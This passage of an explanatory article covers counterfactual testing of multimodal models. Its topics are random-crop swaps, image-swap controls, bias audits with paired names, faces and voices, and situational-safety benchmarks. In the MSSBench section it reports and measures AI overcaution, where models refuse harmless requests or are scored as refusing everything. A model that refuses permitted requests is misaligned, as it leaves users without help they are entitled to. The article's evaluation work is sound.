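The swap barely affected the first three models. Thyme requested a crop for only about one question in ten, so its result is weak evidence about whether it uses them. Pixel Reasoner's drop was small here, but on another benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, random crops lowered its accuracy from 64.4% to 49.3%.

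The last three models lost most of their accuracy, partly because they kept requesting better crops. Mini-o3 averaged 9.1 requests per question, up from 2.1, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit of 12. Runs that reach the limit without an answer count as wrong. Forcing an answer at the limit restored much of Qwen3-VL's lost accuracy but little of Mini-o3's.

Two more runs with new random crops gave similar results. Across the three runs, accuracy was 22.5–24.6% for Mini-o3, 28.8–36.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 38.2–46.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B, all far below the scores with real crops. The 0.5-point rise for DeepEyes corresponds to one question.

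Wang and colleagues measured the effect of one crop at a time by keeping the preceding text fixed and comparing the real crop with random ones. After each crop, they calculated the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option. Replacing the real crop changed this gap by less than 0.01 for 81% of DeepEyes's crops, 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29% of Mini-o3's.

Wang and colleagues then sorted whole runs into groups. A run counts as "Calling Without Looking" if the gap was above 0.95 before the first crop, or if no real crop improved it by at least 0.01 compared with random crops. This group contained 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs on V* and 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. They conclude that the returned crops have no causal effect on the answer in these runs, and that a minority of runs accounts for most of the benefit of cropping.

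The evidence for DeepEyes fits this conclusion fairly well. About three quarters of its crops made almost no difference, even when it was not already nearly certain of the answer. In one example, it received random noise instead of a close-up of a glove and wrote that the glove was indeed flexible and smooth. It still had the full photograph, though, so it may have been ignoring only the crop.

The "without looking" label is misleading for Qwen3-VL-8B, because many runs in that group must have depended on what the crops contained. Another 5.2% of the model's runs requested no crops, so if it had never used the crops in the "without looking" group, random crops could have affected at most about 24% of runs. But when the crops were random, 59.2% of runs reached the request limit and accuracy fell by about 61 points. A model that is already nearly certain can still use a crop to confirm its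 answer. A correct crop can't raise the answer's probability much, but a wrong one can make the model start searching again.

### Three explanations for an unchanged answer

A model may keep its answer after a swap because it trusts the earlier conversation, because it didn't use the new image, or because it couldn't see the difference. Each explanation calls for its own control:

| Possible reason | Control | Which studies ran it |
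| --- | --- | --- |
| It trusts the conversation | A fresh conversation with the second image | Shi and colleagues, Fan and colleagues |
| It didn't look | An explicit notice that the image has changed | None as a full test |
| It couldn't see the difference | A direct question about the changed detail | None with models |

If a model answers correctly in a fresh conversation but incorrectly after the swap, the earlier text probably caused the error. This control doesn't show whether the model used the new image but trusted the text more, or didn't use the image at all. Wang and colleagues have no direct equivalent, because a random crop usually doesn't contain the answer. Their comparison without crops tests whether the full image is enough to answer the question.

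A notice such as "The image has changed since you wrote this" helps separate these two possibilities. If the model then corrects itself, it can use the new image and give up its old text, so it probably hadn't checked the image before the notice. If it repeats the old answer, it may rely on its old text even when told the text is out of date, much as MedGemma-27B kept following the report after a warning. A request to check the image again is weaker because the model isn't told that anything has changed.

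Of these studies, Shi and colleagues came closest to notifying the model that the image had been replaced. They added a line beginning "[VERIFICATION REQUIRED] Image hash mismatch" to the model's own reply. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking from 34.1% to 47.8%, but the Instruct version improved only from 61.3% to 63.1%. A plain notice from the user could have a larger effect, because a model may not take "image hash mismatch" to mean that someone has replaced the image.

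For the geometry example, the direct question would be "How large is the marked angle?" The tester should ask it both in a fresh conversation and after the swap. If the model answers 50° both times but still bases its final answer on 60°, it has read the new image correctly but relied on the old text. If it answers 50° only in the fresh conversation, the earlier text affects even its reading of the image. If it answers 60° both times, it probably can't distinguish the two images.

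Shi and colleagues asked five volunteers a similar question. Each looked for the decisive difference in 50 pairs and found it every time. This shows that people can see the edits, but not that a model can. Correct answers in fresh conversations are better evidence that the models can see them, though some could be lucky guesses.

Poor visual perception probably doesn't explain why the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, missed image swaps. When the second image was unrelated to the question, the model detected the change in 98.3% of cases after the user's request, but in only 35.6% after its own reminder. It could evidently detect the mismatch, but usually didn't respond to it while continuing its own text.

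All of these controls should also include runs in which the image stays the same, because a notice or a request to check may lead a model to abandon a correct answer simply by suggesting that something is wrong.

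## Pairs that test fairness and safety judgements

The image determines the correct answer to a question about a chicken's legs or a fracture. But for questions about fairness and safety, someone must first decide whether the difference between the two images should affect the answer. Fairness audits pair images that differ in a person's apparent race or gender, and usually assume that the model should treat both people alike. In a safety audit, the difference may change the correct answer, because a request that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

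### Job applications under two names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker CVs. Within each pair, they randomly gave one CV a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience did.

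The experiment relied on random assignment instead of exact pairs because an employer who received one CV under two names would probably notice. With an AI model that starts each conversation afresh, a tester can submit the same application twice and change only the name, because the model has no record of the first submission.

The main objection is that names signal more than race. Employers may have inferred from "Latoya" that an applicant grew up poor. Massachusetts birth records give this some support. Among babies with the study's white female names, 91.7% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% for the Black female names. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names within each group and found that names more common among children of better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks. A better address did not narrow the gap between the groups either. Social class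 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although each group had only nine names to compare.

Callback rates also varied between names in the same group, from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony. Emily's rate was 7.9%, so a study that used only Emily and Ebony would have found the opposite result. With about 200 CVs per female name, chance alone could produce this much variation, but one name can't represent a group whether the variation comes from chance or from the names themselves.

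### The first matched images of people

Image audits replace the name with a face, which also conveys more than race or gender. One face in a pair can look older, friendlier or more tired than the other.

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to make PAIRS, a set of 200 images of 50 scenes. Each scene has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. The scenes are ambiguous; a person in hospital scrubs, for example, could be a doctor or a nurse. Fraser and Kiritchenko count an answer as unbiased if the model says the image doesn't give enough information to decide, or if it uses another clue, such as an expensive suit, and gives the same answer for all four people.

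All four models tested, which were open models from 2023, chose the male-dominated occupation significantly more often for men than for women. On questions about social status, three models tended to rate white people higher, and the difference was significant for two of them. The models showed no significant difference by race when asked, for example, whether someone was a burglar or the home-owner, but differences appeared when they wrote freely about the same images. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four associated the Black man with crime and none did so for the white woman.

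The backgrounds in PAIRS differ slightly between versions. Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that it is also a problem if such small differences increase a model's bias. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't show whether the person's race or the background caused a particular answer.

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *SocialCounterfactuals*. They used a technique that keeps the layout of a generated picture largely the same when a word in its description changes. They generated more images than they needed and filtered out the poor ones, which left 171,000 image-text pairs. The set varies race, gender and physical characteristics in combination, so testers can look for, say, a bias against Black women that doesn't appear for Black people or women in general. Howard and colleagues used the set to measure bias and to reduce it through training.

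### Ten faces in the same photograph

A more recent audit, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), started from eight real photographs for each of six occupations. An image generator replaced the face in each photograph ten times, once for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, giving 480 images. Every face in the comparison is edited, which reduces the problem of editing traces.

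In one test, models saw two versions of a photograph and chose the person who appeared likely to earn more. They then answered again with the images in reverse order, and a comparison counted only if they chose the same person both times. The ten groups form 45 pairings. The table gives the share of pairings in which one group won more than 90% of its comparisons with the other.

In another test, the model played a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on an occupation, a short biography and a photograph. Each biography appeared with every photograph for that occupation, which gave 24,000 combinations. For this test, the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if race or gender had no effect.

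| | Lopsided pairings on income (%) | Salary, probability for race | Salary, probability for gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 71.1 | 0.055 | 0.349 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 0.470 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63.0 | below 0.001 | 0.133 |

In the first test, models usually chose men over women and often chose white men over everyone else. The test can make a model look extremely biased even if it wouldn't use stereotypes to set a salary, because the prompt asked models to approximate how people in society judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that knows the stereotypes and follows this instruction will get a high score. The models also had to choose one of the two people, so a slight but consistent preference could decide every comparison.

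The salary test is closer to a real decision, and the evidence there is weaker. Only Llama showed a significant overall effect of race. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out across occupations, so Chen and colleagues also tested each occupation for effects of race, gender and their combination. Chance alone would make about one of these 18 tests per model significant. The actual counts were 11 for Llama, six for Gemini and one for GPT-5.

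Even these results may look more certain than they are. The calculation treats each combination of photograph and biography as a separate cluster, but each edited face appears with 50 biographies. If the generator made one cook's face look older, all 50 recommendations with that face could shift together. Clustering by photograph would account for this, though it would leave only eight clusters per occupation.

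In a third test, models saw one photograph and chose a salary bracket. They generally chose higher brackets for men. But when the team resampled the photographs, the 95% interval for the average gender difference excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question (the questions covered salary and education). For race, the interval excluded zero in four.

Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, captures how much one group's distribution of answers differs from the overall distribution. Its intervals were above zero in all eight combinations for both race and gender. This is poor evidence of bias, because the divergence can't be negative and random variation almost always makes it positive. Shuffling the group labels within each photograph would show how large it gets by chance.

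### What changes along with the face

Chen and colleagues told the generator to keep each person's expression, approximate age and clothing. They had a vision-language model label the faces as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of images, the expression differed from the most common one among the edits of that photograph. This difference could affect answers to a question about whom the model would feel comfortable approaching, but leaving these images out hardly changed the models' preferences on that question (rank correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of results). However, the three labels cannot detect a slightly broader smile. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perceived age may also have changed, but report no similar check for it.

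Keeping the clothing and body the same causes a different problem. A woman's face may end up on a man's body in a man's suit, and the model may react to the mismatch. The gender gap in predicted salary was about 15% when the new face's gender differed from that of the original person and 11% when it matched. The mismatch may have enlarged the gap, but it doesn't explain all of it.

Results for individual occupations depended on the image generator. Chen and colleagues edited 12 of the photographs again with a generator from another company. For Gemini's salary answers, the gender gap had the same direction with both generators in only half of the occupations where it could be compared, the rate expected by chance. For GPT-5's salary answers, the two generators gave the same direction for the gender gap every time, but for race gaps only half the time. Single answers were also unstable. Mirroring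 the photographs changed 18% of the salary answers, although a mirrored face gives no new information about income.

The audit has 48 photographs, so one unusual face is unlikely to decide the result. But each photograph has only one edited face per group. With two, a tester could compare the answers for two Black women in the same scene. If those answers differed as much as the answers for a Black woman and a white woman, the difference between groups could be due to the particular faces. Two faces from the same group form an answer-preserving pair, which is a better baseline here than resubmitting an identical image.

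Faces can also affect decisions based mainly on text. *PopResume* (2026) compared models' scores for CVs with and without a synthetic profile photograph. In 8 of 20 cases, adding the photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of demographic attributes on the score. This is a reason to leave photographs out of automated CV screening unless the job requires them.

### The same words in different voices

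A similar test for speech keeps the words fixed and varies the voice. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,370 recordings of everyday speech. They paired each recording of a man with one of similar length in which a woman of similar age and accent said the same words. Eight audio models received one recording at a time and chose the term that best described the speaker, from options such as "logical" and "emotional", or "lawyer" and "legal assistant".

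If *p_M* is the share of male voices for which a model chooses the stereotypically male term, and *p_F* is the share of female voices, the *log odds ratio* is

log[*p_M* / (1 − *p_M*)] − log[*p_F* / (1 − *p_F*)].

The bias score is zero when the voice makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most biased model, scored 0.63 for professions and 0.34 for adjectives. A model would score 0.63 if it chose the male profession for 58% of male voices and 42% of female voices.

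The published 95% interval for professions, 0.59 to 0.67, is about as narrow as it would be if all 49,320 answers were independent. But each recording produced 36 of those answers. In the worst case, where the 36 carry no more information than one, the standard error would be six times as large, and the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.85, still excluding zero.

Three models showed no significant bias, but two of them, Llama-Omni and Voxtral, were also poor at telling men's voices from women's (36% and 53.5% correct). Their results don't show that they would treat men and women alike if they could hear the difference. A null result in *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) is also uninformative. The paper tested whether stereotypes in the words changed the voice in which a model replied, but the models' output voice was fixed.

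Holtermann and colleagues also gave models the same words as text, preceded by a typical man's or woman's name. Gemini's log odds ratio for professions was then only 0.23. They conclude that voice amplifies bias, but the size of the difference between voice and text depends on how strongly the chosen names signal gender and on what else they signal. Altering the pitch of a recording avoids this problem because the speaker and the words stay the same. This changed how stereotypical the answers were, which is good evidence that the models respond to the sound of the voice.

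### Separating the voice from misheard words

If a model treats two speakers differently, it may have misheard one of them, which matters most when the answer depends on details the person gave. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, had a speech generator read 170 patient descriptions in 36 voices and asked models whether each patient needed surgery. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, recommended surgery for 85.3% of patients with young voices and 73.5% of those with old voices.

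The 11.8-point difference could reflect the speaker's apparent age. But speech-recognition software also got more words wrong for the old voices, 8.9% compared with 6.1%, even though the team had kept the clearest of three attempts at each sentence. To separate the two causes, a tester can transcribe the recordings and give the model the transcripts, errors included. If *A* is the recommendation rate with audio and *T* the rate with transcripts, the effect of the voice is approximately

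(*A_young* − *A_old*) − (*T_young* − *T_old*).

If the transcripts of old voices lowered the recommendation rate by 10 points, for example, the voice itself would account for only about 2 of the 11.8 points.

Tam and Chen did test transcripts, but report the results only for all voices combined. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases with the original text, 14.8% with transcripts and 75.3% with audio. The transcripts' average error rate of 6.4% seems too low to explain a drop of 83 points, so they may have differed from the original text in some other way, such as layout. In any case, the model is so sensitive to the form of the text that the age difference can't safely be attributed to the voice.

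Transcripts from separate software are also an imperfect substitute, because the audio model may get different words wrong. A useful second check is to ask the model to repeat the words in each recording and keep only the pairs it repeats correctly. Recognition errors seem to be a smaller concern for gender. *AHELM* (2025) compared how well models transcribed the same sentences spoken by men and women and found no significant difference for most models, though a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed women significantly more accurately.

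This check matters more for accent than for gender. *VIBE* (2026) reports that accent significantly affected the answers in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, after correcting for the number of tests. An unfamiliar accent could change the answers because the model associates the accent with a group of people or because the model misses some words.

Unnatural-sounding synthetic speech could also affect the result. To check this, three people recorded some of the scripts in *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a test of how audio models respond to cues in a voice or its background. The rate of fair answers was 7.4% for the human recordings and 4.5% for the synthetic ones, so artificial voices were not the main reason for the low scores.

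### Equal treatment can still be wrong

A model can treat every group alike by making the same unjustified judgement about everyone. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models with questions about 1,505 photographs of real faces. Some questions supplied the evidence needed for an answer, such as a statement that a job candidate was qualified. Others asked about something a face can't show, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, and the correct answer was "Cannot tell". The images aren't paired, so differences in results between groups could come from other features of the photographs.

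| | Sound answers (%) | Unsupported judgements (%) | Largest gap between groups (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 21.9 | 99.0 | 0.7 |

The second column covers only questions whose gold answer is "Cannot tell", and the third gives the difference in that rate between groups. Llama has the smallest gap because it made a judgement about almost everyone. An audit that measured only whether answers differed between groups would have ranked Llama first.

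GPT-5.2 seems to have had a different problem. It gave unsound answers to 22.9% of all questions, but unsupported judgements can account for at most 6.9 percentage points of that. The rest must come mainly from questions that supplied the evidence, where the model may have declined to answer or ignored that evidence. A fairness benchmark therefore needs gold answers as well as matched people, and some questions for which "Cannot tell" is wrong.

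### The same request in two scenes

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to light a charcoal barbecue and attaches a photograph. If the photograph shows a garden, the model should explain how. If it shows a closed garage, the model should warn about carbon monoxide and advise against lighting the barbecue there. The question is the same in both cases, so the model can recognise the danger only from the image.

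*Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) describes one such benchmark, MSSBench. It has 1,960 combinations of image and request, half of them safe and half unsafe. In 1,200, the model acts as a chat assistant, and in 760 it directs a physical assistant such as a household robot. The original test covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o sorted most replies into safe and unsafe categories, and the score was the share that matched the gold label.

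*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports that the models often failed to recognise unsafe situations, especially when directing a physical assistant. They did better with an accurate written description of the image, which suggests that some failures came from misreading the scene and not from poor judgement about safety. The paper lists the benchmark's size as 1,820 combinations, so scores from different years may not cover the same items.

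Both halves have to count, because a model that refuses everything gets the unsafe half entirely right. Averaging the two halves isn't enough either:

| Behaviour | Unsafe half correct (%) | Safe half correct (%) | Average (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refuses | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Always helps | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Refuses too often | 90 | 50 | 70 | 40–50 |
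| Errs equally both ways | 70 | 70 | 70 | 40–70 |

The last two models have the same average, but one would frustrate users who make harmless requests and the other would help with three in ten dangerous ones. Reporting each half separately shows this difference. Pair accuracy also helps show whether the model responds to the scene.

A reply can also both help and warn. *Think in Safety* (2025), which used MSSBench to test reasoning models, found that the automatic scoring marked some useful replies to safe requests as wrong because they mentioned risks. One such reply recommended a heavy-duty drill and stressed safety. Three people judged the replies instead. They checked whether the model needlessly refused safe requests and whether it identified the danger in unsafe ones. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable, even though the images and requests are the same.

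### When people disagree about the answer

For some pairs, reasonable people disagree about whether the answer should change. Fraser and Kiritchenko expect the same answer for everyone when the question is whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. They are less sure about stories. A model that writes about discrimination only when the person pictured is Black may be acknowledging something real or repeating a stereotype. They suggest the right answer depends on how people use the model.

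The surgery question raises a similar problem. Tam and Chen regard a difference between young and old voices as bias, but age can affect the risks of an operation. If the description doesn't give the patient's age, a doctor might reasonably consider how old the voice sounds. The benchmark could avoid the dispute by stating the age in every description, so that the voice adds no relevant information.

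Researchers can disagree about what an image shows. PAIRS includes a scene in which the person could be a pilot or a flight attendant, and the test depends on that ambiguity. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) reused the images but relabelled an "airplane" scene as "pilot", on the grounds that it clearly showed pilots. This change makes "I can't tell" a wrong answer instead of a good one. Three of the paper's authors relabelled the whole set in two hours.

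Taking a majority vote on each image can hide such disagreement or even reverse it. Suppose ten people judge whether a model should help with a request in two scenes:

| Judgement | People |
| --- | --- |
| Help in the first scene, refuse in the second | 4 |
| Help in both | 3 |
| Refuse in both | 3 |

Seven of the ten people would help in the first scene, and seven would refuse in the second. Majority voting therefore labels the pair as answer-changing, although six of the ten would give the same answer in both scenes. To detect this, a benchmark has to record each person's judgements of the two scenes together.

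The builders should publish these individual judgements and describe who made them, since views on fairness and acceptable risk may differ between countries and groups. They should also list every acceptable reply for each variant, such as "Cannot tell" or help with a warning. Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees can then provide the main accuracy score. For disputed pairs, it is more informative to report how often the model changes its answer and which human position it matches, without counting any position as an error. If the builders drop the disputed pairs, they should report how many there were, because the remaining pairs will make the judgements look easier than they are.
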